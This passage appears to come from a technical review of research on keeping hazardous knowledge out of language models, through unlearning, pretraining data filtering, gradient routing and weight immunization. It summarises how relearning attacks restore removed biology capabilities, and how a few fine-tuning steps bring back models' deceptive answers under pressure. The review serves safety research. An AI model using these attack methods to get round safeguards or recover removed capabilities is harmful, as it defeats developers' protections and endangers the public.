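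Deeb and Roger also taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning, then applied unlearning to them. Their results suggest that testing on freshly taught facts may make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from pretraining. Researchers often use such facts because they can then compare the unlearned model with one that never learned them.

### How little it takes

The attack can work with far fewer than 628 questions. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered most of the hazardous capabilities of RMU models by fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples. Removing particular directions from the models' activations had a similar effect. The knowledge must therefore have remained in the models after unlearning. The researchers question whether unlearning has any advantage over training a model to refuse.

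*Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) cites several studies, including Hu and colleagues' *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), in which unlearned knowledge returned after fine-tuning on a few related, or even unrelated, examples.

McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned Zephyr models to undo unlearning by three methods, one of them their own. Training for 200 steps, with eight passages per step, restored nearly all of the WMDP-Bio performance. Ordinary encyclopedia text was enough to restore the models treated with the two older methods. The researchers' own method held up better against that text but not against biology papers, and they conclude that none of the methods is robust to fine-tuning.

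### Why the knowledge comes back

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, trace the problem to which parts of the activations unlearning changes. Across many passages, activations vary mostly along a few directions, called dominant components. The many remaining directions are called minor components. The researchers found that unlearning mainly shifts activations along the dominant components. A relearning attack reverses those shifts most easily, often by more than 90%, and leaves more of the changes along minor components in place.

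Under simplifying assumptions, they derive how much of the unlearning an attack reverses along component k:

share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c · σₖ² · T)

T is the number of attack steps, σₖ² is the variance of the activations along that component, and c is a positive constant. Suppose that one component has 100 times the variance of another. By the time an attacker has reversed 99% of the change along the strong component, they have reversed about 4.5% along the weak one. Getting to 99% there would take 100 times as many steps. (Xiao and colleagues argue that the attacker may never get there, because the updates along weak components differ from passage to passage and tend to cancel out.)

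The obvious remedy is to unlearn along the minor components, so their method removes the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss. They tried it with RMU and with "MLP breaking", which trains some of the model's internal outputs on forget text to be at right angles to their original values. They also combined it with CIR, an existing technique that instead removes dominant components from each weight update. The table gives scores for Llama-3.1-8B on a cleaned-up set of WMDP-Bio questions, using Deeb and Roger's held-out test.

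| Method | After unlearning (%) | After the attack (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| RMU, minor components | 28.0 | 48.7 | 46.5 |
| MLP breaking | 29.9 | 58.8 | 58.7 |
| MLP breaking, minor components | 29.1 | 57.5 | 60.3 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR, minor components | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

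By itself, the new method lowers the biology score after an attack by only about one point, whereas adding CIR lowers it by 29. When CIR is already in place, the new method lowers the score by another three points on biology and nearly six on cybersecurity. Since CIR also avoids the dominant components, these results support the explanation more than they support the new method itself. The number of components removed also matters. With only two removed, the biology score after the attack was 36.7%, which is worse than with CIR alone.

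Still, 26.4% is about what guessing would give, and the model kept almost all of its general ability. That is a much better result than any Deeb and Roger saw. But the attack was fine-tuning on related questions, and Xiao and colleagues leave some other ways of recovering knowledge, such as jailbreak prompts, to later work.

### Unlearning a behaviour

Researchers also use unlearning to change a model's behavior rather than remove knowledge. Tang and Khanna wanted to stop two models with 32 billion weights each from endorsing falsehoods under pressure. The models could already give the right answers, so there was no fact to delete. The researchers built a contrastive forget set by posing each question in a neutral setting and in one that rewards the false answer, then keeping only the questions that the model answered truthfully in the first setting and deceptively in the second. They then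 trained the model to detect the pressure and still answer truthfully. Deceptive answers fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in one model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in the other.

Ten fine-tuning steps on deceptive examples undid most of this. An automatic check flagged 7% and 3% of answers as false before the attack, and 79% and 59% after it. Examples built from questions that the developer hadn't used worked about as well. But under the same kind of attack, the original models gave in on only 31% and 44% of the questions where they had previously resisted. The attack mostly restored an old behavior, which was easier than teaching a new one.

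Adding simulated attacks to a simpler version of the training, much as TAR does, kept the flagged rate at 11% and 4% in the two models after ten steps. But an attacker who used three times the simulated learning rate raised it to 50% and 73%. The hardened models also followed harmless instructions from the people deploying them less often, with adherence falling from 55% to 45% in one model and from 75% to 71% in the other. This is closer to hardening a refusal than to removing a capability, so it shows little about how durable the removal of knowledge can be.

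### Putting the removal back

McKinney and colleagues take a different approach to fine-tuning, which is to accept that it undoes unlearning and make the unlearning cheap to repeat. Their method, K-FADE, chooses a weight change that suppresses the forget set as much as possible for a given disturbance to everything else:

change in weights ∝ (G + λI)⁻¹ g

The vector g is the direction that most increases the error on forget text. The matrix G measures how strongly the model's outputs on the retain set respond to each change in the weights. G is very large, so it is approximated. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the weight change in directions that strongly affect those outputs. The small term λI keeps the calculation stable.

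On Zephyr, eight such steps brought WMDP-Bio down to 30.1%, about the same as RMU, but changed the model's answers to 30,000 everyday instructions only a little over half as much. If someone later fine-tunes the model, the provider can add the stored difference back:

new weights = fine-tuned weights + (unlearned weights − original weights)

Adding the stored change to a model's weights takes one addition per weight and no training. It lowered the WMDP-Bio score again even in models that had just been trained on part of the forget set, and K-FADE's stored change worked better than those of the other methods.

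The technique suits a company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company can repeat the addition after every customer's training run. It does nothing for an open-weight model, because someone who has fine-tuned a downloaded copy to recover the knowledge has no reason to remove it again.

### Copying the model into a fresh network

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model would still relearn quickly if, after unlearning, it behaved exactly like one that had never seen the forget set.

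Researchers trained a model with 100 million weights on 2 billion tokens, half English and half Korean, and another of the same size on the English half alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages, until the difference almost disappeared. To simulate an attacker trying to restore the Korean, they fine-tuned the models on Korean for 500 steps at several learning rates and counted the attacker's best result. The bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the English-only one, even though the two had behaved almost identically before this fine-tuning.

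A third network started from random weights and learned to match the same outputs. It learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The researchers saw the same pattern in arithmetic when they removed multiplication and division but kept addition and subtraction.

The likely reason is that many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, and training tends to find one close to where it began. A model that already processes Korean needs only modest changes to stop showing that ability, so most of the internal computation behind it remains. A new network trained only on that model's outputs starts without this computation and learns little Korean, because the outputs contain little of it.

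Copying also helped when the teacher was an ordinary unlearned model rather than an ideal one. Lee and colleagues unlearned models in three ways, including gradient difference and RMU, and distilled each into a randomly initialised network. The copies relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to a model trained on filtered data. The result depended on the teacher, however. In arithmetic, the copy of the RMU model resisted relearning less well. The RMU model itself still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems it was supposed to forget and only 62% of the problems it was supposed to remember, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method.

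So distillation can make restoring an unlearned capability almost as hard as teaching it to a model that never had it. It can't make an attack harder than that, and such teaching can take little effort, as Glarou and Jaggi found with medical papers.

Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned one:

starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · noise

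With α at 0 nothing changes, and with α and β both at 1 the network is fully random. The larger α is, the more training it takes to repair the damage and the better the repaired model resists relearning. At the strongest settings, it did so as well as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, with 60–80% of the compute. The method may save even more work in sorting the data, because it needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining documents, while filtering requires a judgement on every one.

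The results were weaker on a more realistic task. With Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google, the method slowed the relearning of WMDP-Bio across seven kinds of attack, but the model's MMLU score fell by about 4.9%. Other methods offered a similar balance of resistance and general ability. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained the copy too little, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Gemma's pretraining did. They may be right, but their evidence for near-complete removal comes from small models and artificial tasks. A developer who already plans to distil a large model into a cheaper one could unlearn first at little extra cost.

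### Blocking knowledge the model never had

Unlearning normally targets something a model has already learned. In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead try to make it hard for a model to learn a subject it has not been trained on. This defence against acquiring new capabilities is the closest that unlearning research comes to making a model hard to extend.

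The method relies on a property of the small units, called gates, inside each layer. A gate combines its inputs h into a single number u, then passes u through a curve φ that is nearly flat when u is very negative. In training, the update to the gate's weights is proportional to

c · φ′(u) · h

where φ′(u) is the slope of the curve at u, and c depends on the rest of the network. Where the curve is flat, a training step barely changes the gate.

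A model's outputs can't show whether unlearning removed a capability or only hid it. Two toy networks can both output zero on a forbidden input while one has an internal activation of 1 and the other has an activation of 0.1. After one identical training step, the second network has learned only a hundredth as much as the first, because its update is ten times smaller and its weaker activation reduces the effect of that update by another factor of ten.

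Gradient sealing applies the idea in three stages.

1. The developer briefly fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on sample text from the forbidden subject.
2. The developer compares the copy with the original and picks out the gates whose u rose most.
3. The developer throws the copy away, goes back to the original weights and trains them to minimise the loss below.

loss = L_suppress + λₛ · E[ max(0, u − τ)² ] + λᵣ · L_retain

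L_suppress makes forbidden answers unlikely, and L_retain preserves ordinary performance. The middle term pushes u at the chosen gates below a negative threshold τ, such as −4. Unlike TAR, the method simulates fine-tuning only once, to find the gates, so it needs much less computation.

To test acquisition, the researchers used facts about invented authors. Each model had learned facts about 180 of them and nothing about another 20. The attacker fine-tuned the model on ten facts about each of those 20. The defender had either ten other facts about each of the same authors or, in an easier version, the attacker's own facts. The scores below measure how much of each answer, counting back from the end, the model predicted without a mistake after five passes through the attacker's data.

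| Model | Undefended (%) | Sealed with other facts (%) | Sealed with the attacker's facts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

Sealing works fairly well when the developer knows exactly what the attacker will teach, but a real developer usually won't. In the middle column, the benefit is small for most models and absent for two, including the largest, even though the attacker's facts still concern the same 20 authors.

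Li and colleagues also recorded the attacker's best score while the model kept at least 90% of its general usefulness. Sealing with other facts lowered that score from 50% to 28% for the smallest Llama model but raised it from 54% to 86% for the 8-billion-weight one. The undefended 8-billion-weight model may have lost its usefulness sooner, after which its scores no longer counted, but an attacker would still have got more from the sealed version.

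Measurements inside the models suggest why the protection is partial. One experiment with Qwen3.5-2B blocked all training in the 10% of gates in each layer that had responded most to the sample text. The model still learned about three-quarters as much as it did without the block, so most of the learning did not depend on those gates. In a sealed version of the same model, u was below the threshold only 3.3% of the time at the chosen gates, and the attack reduced this to 0.6%.

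The method looks better on restoration, but barely better than plain RMU, which does nothing to block future learning. After 125 attack steps, Zephyr models scored 65.4% on WMDP-Bio without a defence, 34.8% with RMU and 34.1% with sealing. McKinney and colleagues had restored nearly all of an RMU model's score, on the same base model, with fewer passages but a learning rate two and a half times as high. The texts and the RMU versions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that both defences survived mainly because the 125-step attack was mild.

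Sealing still allows harmless training. Three sealed models fine-tuned on economics reached almost the same prediction error as undefended ones. The closer analyses all come from single training runs, so small differences between methods could be chance. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the defence depends on the developer's sample text using the same gates as whatever an attacker later teaches the model.

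## Does knowledge left out of pretraining stay out?

Knowledge that a developer leaves out of pretraining stays out until someone teaches it to the model. Estimates of how much training that takes range from 1.5 to over ten times the amount needed to reverse unlearning, depending on how the developer filtered the data and what counts as having learned the subject. One filtered model resisted relearning well through about 10,000 steps of training on biology papers, but passed 60% on WMDP-Bio after about 126 steps of training on the test's own questions.

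### How Deep Ignorance filtered its data

O'Brien and colleagues wanted a model without the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. Their pretraining data held about 410 million documents, so they built a multi-stage filter to find the few relevant ones without using much compute.

1. A language model read 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics and listed technical terms that ordinary text rarely contains. After a second check, and after dropping terms that were too common in general biology, the researchers had 6,178 terms.
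2. A program searched every document for these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two and passed without further checks.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, read the remaining ones in pieces. It rejected a document if any piece scored above a low threshold.

The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more listed terms. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter second phase. The weak version did the same in the main phase but used the classifier in the second, where it removed 4.96%. Most of the removed text was probably harmless. In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about other subjects.

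Building and applying the filter took only 0.83% as much computation as training one model, even with the classifier running in both phases.

The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens richer in science and instructions. They replaced the removed documents with other text so that every model trained on the same amount. The scores below are percentages, and guessing would give about 25% on each test.

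| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio without the easily guessed questions | 43 | 35 | 34 |
| WMDP-Bio with each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

The filtered models still scored much better than chance on the full test. But the models trained with the strong filter scored at chance when they couldn't compare the answer options. Much of the above-chance performance on the full test therefore seems to have come from cues in the wording of the answers.

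A filter might also lower scores by removing text that resembles a biology quiz, so that the model lacks practice with such questions rather than knowledge of biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the unfiltered model and a filtered one on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents that excluded the unwanted biology. Both models gained about two points, and the gap of nearly ten points between them stayed the same, so a lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

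### Why absence should cost more to undo

A handful of examples can be enough to reverse unlearning, however much the model knows, because the knowledge is still stored and only has to be made usable again. If a model never learned a subject, the attacker's data has to supply every fact. The attacker therefore needs a source for all of that knowledge, and the effort should grow with how much they want the model to learn.

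That source may be harder to get than the computing time. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good training data could become the main obstacle, although they accept that the relationship between the effort spent on such data and the results of training on it is poorly understood.

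Filtered pretraining still teaches a model English, chemistry and general biology, however, so the model should learn from a virology paper much faster than a network with random weights would. Filtering can force an attacker to teach the model the missing subject, but not the subjects it builds on.

### Ten thousand steps on biology papers

To test this, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models for two passes through 24,453 papers about the unwanted topics. They ran the attack four times, changing all the weights in two runs and using low-rank fine-tuning in the other two. The longest attack in the earlier studies they compared lasted 3,000 steps.

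The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training. The latter had gone through circuit breaking, either alone or with extra training against simulated interference with their activations. Filtering did better in every comparison except one, an attack that altered a model's activations directly. That attack worked only when the model could see all four answer options, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the model to exploit cues in the answers.

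They also tried to do better than absence by adding false information. A language model rewrote the biology papers with wrong names and numbers, and the researchers mixed the results into the second phase of training. This slightly slowed relearning on the multiple-choice test, but on other measures it tended to raise the models' scores. The false papers may have made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better. (Glarou and Jaggi had more success in medicine, but they trained their model to predict medical text badly rather than to believe false claims.)

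### 126 steps on test questions

Rosati and colleagues attacked the publicly released model with the strong filter and soon overcame its resistance. The two attacks differ in almost every respect.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | 24,453 biology papers | 1,020 WMDP-Bio questions |
| Material per step | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
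| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 and 0.00003 |
| Test | WMDP-Bio without easily guessed questions, and with answers scored separately | 255 other questions from the ordinary test |
| Score before the attack | About 35% and 24% | 40.8% |
| Result | Still resistant after about 10,000 steps | 61.8% after about 126 steps at the higher rate |

The learning rate clearly matters, since the model had reached only 47.6% after 510 steps at the lower of the two rates that Rosati and colleagues used. But O'Brien and colleagues' rate was two-thirds of the higher one, which succeeded, and that small difference is unlikely to explain why Rosati's attack needed about 126 steps while O'Brien's ran for 10,000.

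The training material is a better explanation. At six questions per step, 126 steps cover 756 questions, less than one pass through the training set. If each question is about 100 tokens long, the attack used roughly one four-thousandth as much text as O'Brien and colleagues' attack. So little text seems unlikely to teach a model much virology.

The attacked model also scored 61.8%, higher than the 52.8% that the unfiltered model scored without an attack. Recovering the filtered knowledge alone would not explain that difference. The model could have learned some biology from the practice questions, since many cover related facts. It could also have learned how the test's writers word correct answers. The three models that O'Brien and colleagues used to find guessable questions scored between 50% and 55% when given only the answer options. A model trained on hundreds of these questions could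 plausibly do better, so much of the rise to 61.8% may have little to do with biology. Repeating the attack and scoring the model only on the questions that are hard to guess would show how much.

So the two results conflict less than they seem to. Rosati and colleagues showed that someone can quickly give the filtered model a high WMDP-Bio score, which does contradict the other result. But they trained the model on questions, so they didn't test how quickly it learns biology from papers. Still, their attack shows that "10,000 steps" describes resistance to one kind of training text at one learning rate, not the least effort an attacker would need.

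The filtered model did last longer than the other defended models. At the higher learning rate, nine of those took between 20 and 66 steps to pass 60%. But they were built on Llama models, which have had much more pretraining, and Rosati and colleagues' comparison includes no unfiltered Deep Ignorance model. Some of the extra resistance may therefore come from the underlying model learning slowly rather than from the filter.

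### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing whole documents is wasteful when only a sentence or two is about the unwanted subject, and it misses such sentences in documents that otherwise look harmless. Even a few sentences can matter. For example, GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, picked up some basic French from the occasional French phrases in them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

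The study compared two ways to filter a token. Loss masking lets the model read the medical words but doesn't train it to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical word with a placeholder, so the model never sees it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model can still learn something about medical words from reading them.

Tokens have to be labelled in context, because "virus" may refer to medicine in one document and to computer security in another. Rathi and Radford started with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many separate features that each tend to respond to a particular topic. They used language models to describe the features and pick out the 600 medical ones. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running this process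 on all the pretraining data would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a much smaller classifier.

Token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering for the same loss of medical ability. The largest models trained with token filtering scored near chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. Their answers to health questions in ordinary language included the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria", and were correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's.

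Filtering tokens also made the models easier to control. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to decline health questions and answer everything else. The token-filtered model declined new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of other questions. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The researchers think the token-filtered model only had to detect unfamiliar words. This helps a developer who wants to block all of medicine. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so the developer could not easily allow one and refuse the other.

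### How model size changes the cost

Rathi and Radford's largest model trained with tokens removed from its data predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth as much computation. With document filtering, the matching unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth as much. Both gaps grew with model size, so filtering held back larger models more.

The 7,000-fold figure compares two ways of *pretraining* a model. It doesn't measure how much more work an attacker must do, because an attacker starts with a finished model that already handles language and biology and only needs to train it on medicine.

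Rathi and Radford measured that cost separately. They fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model of the same size, using whichever learning rate got there soonest. They also attacked a model that had learned medicine and then gone through RMU. At 1.8 billion weights, the filtered models needed this much more training text than the unlearned one:

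| Method | Text needed, compared with RMU |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times |
| Token filtering, loss masking | 3 times |
| Token filtering, removal | 13 times |

Document filtering did much worse in Rathi and Radford's study than in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, where it beat other defences by more than a factor of ten. The studies used different subjects, model sizes and competing methods. Rathi and Radford also measured success by how well the model predicted medical prose, as Glarou and Jaggi did, which is probably an easier target than answering questions. Their result still suggests that removing documents may add little resistance when the attacker can choose the learning rate and has plenty of text on the subject.

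For every method, attacking a larger model took a smaller fraction of the compute needed to pretrain it, although that fraction fell faster for RMU than for filtering. The attack itself can still take more compute. If a bigger model takes 100 times as much compute to pretrain and ten times as much to attack, the fraction falls to a tenth of what it was. Relative to the compute needed to start over, filtering therefore protects larger models less, even though they end up further behind in medicine.

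These trends come from small models, and Rathi and Radford warn that they might reverse in larger ones, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that slipped through the filter. They call for tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

In 2025, Anthropic, the AI company where Rathi works, published a study called *Enhancing model safety through pretraining data filtering*. According to Rathi and Radford, it used classifiers to remove documents related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They cite it and Deep Ignorance as evidence that good document filters effectively suppress capabilities related to these weapons.

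### What happens when the labels are wrong?

Every filter makes mistakes. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time, and those labels were also imperfect. To test how much errors matter, they flipped some of the classifier's decisions and trained new models. When there were few errors to begin with, even a small increase made filtering much less effective.

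A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, which removes more of the unwanted text but also a lot of harmless text. Rathi and Radford found that this works if the model is large enough and has enough training to learn the harmless subjects from what is left. But the most aggressive filters made the models worse at everything.

A different approach is to keep all the data and control where in the network the model learns from it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed a method that confines unwanted knowledge to one part of the network, which the developer then deletes. It changes the usual training update by adding a mask:

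change in w = −α · m · (slope of the loss with respect to w)

Here w is a single weight and α is the learning rate. The mask m depends on both the weight and the token. When m is 1 the weight learns normally, and when m is 0 it learns nothing from that token. (This is a slight simplification, because the method applies the mask to signals passing between layers rather than to each weight separately.)

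The procedure has three steps.

1. *Expand.* The developer adds new units with random weights to some of the network's layers.
2. *Route.* The developer trains the whole network from scratch on all the data. For selected tokens in text labelled as unwanted, the mask stops the original units in those layers from learning, so the new units have to do it. The developer can also set the mask below zero, which pushes the original units away from the unwanted text. Ordinary text trains every unit as usual.
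3. *Ablate.* The developer deletes the new units and briefly fine-tunes what is left on ordinary text to repair the damage.

Gradient routing is useful when labels are missing because all the units are active whenever the model reads something. Suppose a developer has labelled only half the forest stories and wants a model that can't write about forests. A filter would remove the labelled half, and the model would learn about forests from the rest. With gradient routing, the new units learn about forests from the labelled stories and also help the model predict the words in the unlabelled ones. Little error remains for the original units to correct, so they learn less about forests. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption.

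Researchers trained a model with 303 million weights and directed what it learned about only the word "California" into a single number in its activations. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Sacramento" were also closely associated with that number.

The forest example is close to one of their experiments. They trained models with 28 million weights on simple children's stories, a fifth of which mentioned forests, trees or woodland, and varied how many of those stories were labelled. They then fine-tuned each model on 64 forest stories to see how much of the ability came back. Filtering limited this recovery best when all the labels were present. When some were missing, gradient routing worked better than filtering, both before and after the fine-tuning. An alternative with separate modules for forest stories and everything else failed unless every label was present,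 because its forest module was never active on unlabelled stories and so could not absorb anything from them.

But the more text Cloud and colleagues routed, the worse the finished model did on stories without forests. Results also depended heavily on which text they routed, which part of the network they sent it to and how strong they made the mask.

The researchers also tried the method on virology in a model with 700 million weights, labelling just 20 words, among them "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the chosen units damaged the model badly, and hurt its predictions of ordinary web text slightly more than those of biology papers. After 32 steps of repair and 20 steps of retraining on two biology papers, its error was 0.182 above the starting level on biology papers but only 0.032 above on ordinary text. The gap was almost as large when the researchers left the 20 labelled words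 out of the calculation, so the method had affected more than those words.

This is good evidence of absorption, but it only weakly supports the idea that the safeguard is useful. An increase of 0.182 means that the model gives the correct next token about 17% less probability than before, on average. The model may still know a lot of virology. An attack using two papers is also very mild compared with one using 24,453, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

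In 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a later method in the same family, called selective gradient masking. Rathi and Radford find this family attractive because the model's internal representation of a topic helps with the sorting, which should in principle let these methods tolerate weak labels. It is less clear how well selective gradient masking withstands the attacks that filtered models have faced. Rosati and colleagues left it out of their comparison because there was no public model to test.

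Token filtering can also make some use of poor labels. Rathi and Radford trained a weak classifier and used its labels to train a larger one, which made fewer mistakes than the weak one. This worked for tokens but not for documents. A developer with rough labels can therefore either improve them before training or rely on absorption during training. No experiment described here compares the two at the size of a modern model.

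### Which abilities can a developer leave out?

Filtering works best on precise facts that appear in a small part of the training data. It is much less effective against tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without specialist knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested two 1.7-billion-parameter models that another group had trained, one on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The filtered model was only slightly better at resisting fine-tuning on harmful answers, and it was much more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt included examples of a model doing so.

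Even for factual knowledge, the boundaries of a subject are hard to draw. For example, treating a disease requires some of the same biology as spreading one. Cloud and colleagues point out that a narrow filter may leave enough general biology for a model to work out dangerous details, while a filter broad enough to prevent that could make the model useless for biology. They hope gradient routing can lessen this trade-off by isolating a smaller set of abilities, but they don't claim to eliminate it.

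The keyword list from Deep Ignorance shows how this affects harmless uses. A random sample of its terms includes "inactivated vaccine", "microcephaly" and "bioinformatics". The strong filter removes any document that mentions two or more listed terms. A clinic that downloaded the model might find gaps in its information about vaccination that a broad exam such as MMLU would barely detect. O'Brien and colleagues accept that removing so much text may have effects that standard tests miss, though they expect better classifiers to reduce the problem.

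A filter that detects text about a subject can also miss text on other topics that makes a model more capable in that subject. Rathi and Radford's classifier detects medical knowledge, but a passage on statistics or laboratory technique might improve a model's medical ability without containing any medical facts. They suggest choosing what to remove by estimating each passage's influence on the unwanted ability, but nobody yet knows how to do this for a whole pretraining dataset without a great deal of computation.

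A model can probably reason its way to some facts it never read, but not others. A model that understands springs and levers might work out how a pin-tumbler lock opens, but it couldn't deduce which manufacturer shipped a faulty batch of locks in a particular year. Much of experimental biology can't be deduced either, because someone had to run the experiments to find out. General principles and ways of solving problems are easier to reconstruct, and a model that can look things up or read a supplied document doesn't need to reconstruct them.

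These experiments can't settle the question because the models were small and had little ability to reason at length. Rathi and Radford argue that filtering would still help even if a more advanced model could work out the missing knowledge, because it would have to do so step by step and a monitoring system could detect this. That argument is reasonable when a company runs the model on its own servers, but a user can run an open-weight model without the monitor.

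## Can the weights themselves be made slow to train?

A developer can rewrite a finished model's weights so that its answers stay the same but ordinary fine-tuning wrecks it. The rewriting takes seconds, and the developer doesn't need to guess what an attacker will teach the model. However, it also blocks harmless fine-tuning, and an attacker who recognises it can undo it for far less than the cost of pretraining. In another approach, the developer keeps secret which weights it trained. So far this has only made fine-tuning less effective, and only in small, barely trained models.

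Neither approach removes any knowledge. Both interfere with the training process itself, which depends on the shape of the loss.

### Why steep surfaces force small steps

A model with a single weight w and a loss of ½hw² has its lowest loss when w is 0. The number h is the curvature, or how quickly the slope changes as w changes. The slope at w is hw, so one training step at learning rate α changes w to (1 − αh)w. If α is 1/h, the weight reaches 0 in one step. If α is more than 2/h, every step overshoots and lands farther from 0, so the loss keeps growing, which is called divergence. A larger h therefore requires a lower learning rate to avoid divergence.

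With only one weight, a low learning rate doesn't slow training on a steep slope, because the large gradient makes up for it. Training slows when weights with different curvatures share a learning rate. Suppose the curvature is 100 for one weight and 1 for another. The learning rate must stay below 0.02 or the first weight will diverge. At 0.01, the first weight reaches its optimum in one step, but the second closes only 1% of its remaining distance per step and needs about 460 steps to close 99% of it. If the larger curvature were 1 million, the learning rate would have to shrink to match, and the second weight would need about 4.6 million steps.

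A real model has billions of weights. Its curvatures form a huge table, or matrix, called the Hessian, which records how the slope for each weight changes as any weight moves. The Hessian stretches some directions more than others, and its singular values are the amounts of stretching. The largest, σ₁, is the steepest curvature in any direction.

Rosati and colleagues considered two other ways to slow training before settling on curvature. The first was to trap the attacker's training in a poor local minimum, as Henderson and colleagues had hoped to do. But such minima seem to be rare in large networks, finding them takes too much computation, and adding noise during training can move a model out of one. The second was to start the attacker far from the weights they want, which is hard because a pretrained model is already close to good weights for most tasks.

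### Steps that suffice and steps that are necessary

The theory behind the method consists of two standard bounds on the number of training steps, T:

plain gradient descent: T ≥ (L · D / ε)²

Nesterov's accelerated method: T ≥ √(2 · L · D² / ε) − 1

D is the distance between the starting weights and the weights training is approaching. L is the maximum rate at which the slope of the loss can change, and is at least σ₁ of the Hessian. In the first bound, ε is how small the slope must be for training to count as finished. In the second, ε is how close the loss must get to its minimum, and the loss surface is assumed to be bowl-shaped. Multiplying L by 10,000 multiplies the number of steps in the first bound by 100 million and in the second by about 100.

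Both bounds give a number of training steps after which an attacker is certain to succeed, but the attacker may succeed much sooner. Rosati and colleagues call them lower bounds, but they derive them by calculating how many steps bring an upper bound on the remaining error down to ε. To prove resistance, a developer would need to establish a minimum number of steps that every attack must take.

No method that uses only slopes can guarantee faster convergence than Nesterov's method across all bowl-shaped losses. But this means only that some losses are slow to minimise, and a particular model's loss may not be one of them.

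Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, derive a bound that applies to the loss at hand. It uses the condition number κ, the largest curvature divided by the smallest. In simplified form, after t steps,

remaining error ≥ (1 − 1/κ)³ᵗ · (starting error) − (a term that grows with the slopes met along the way)

If the condition number κ is 1,000, the bound guarantees that at least 74% of the starting error, minus the last term, remains after 100 steps. When the slopes are large, the last term can cancel the rest, and the bound guarantees nothing. A developer who wants a guarantee therefore needs a high condition number and gentle slopes. Even then, the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss and an attacker who uses the whole dataset at every step, which isn't how people fine-tune language models.

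### Making one task steep

Ideally, a developer would raise the condition number only for harmful training. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as immunized if harmful training has a much higher condition number than it would without the model, the original task has one no higher than before, and the model still does that task well.

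The analysis covers linear models where the attacker trains only a final layer. In that setting, if the datasets for the two tasks vary along the same directions, in the same order of importance, no model can make one task harder to train without doing the same to the other. This is discouraging for subjects where harmful and harmless material look alike. The method also worked on some non-linear image classifiers, which the theory doesn't cover.

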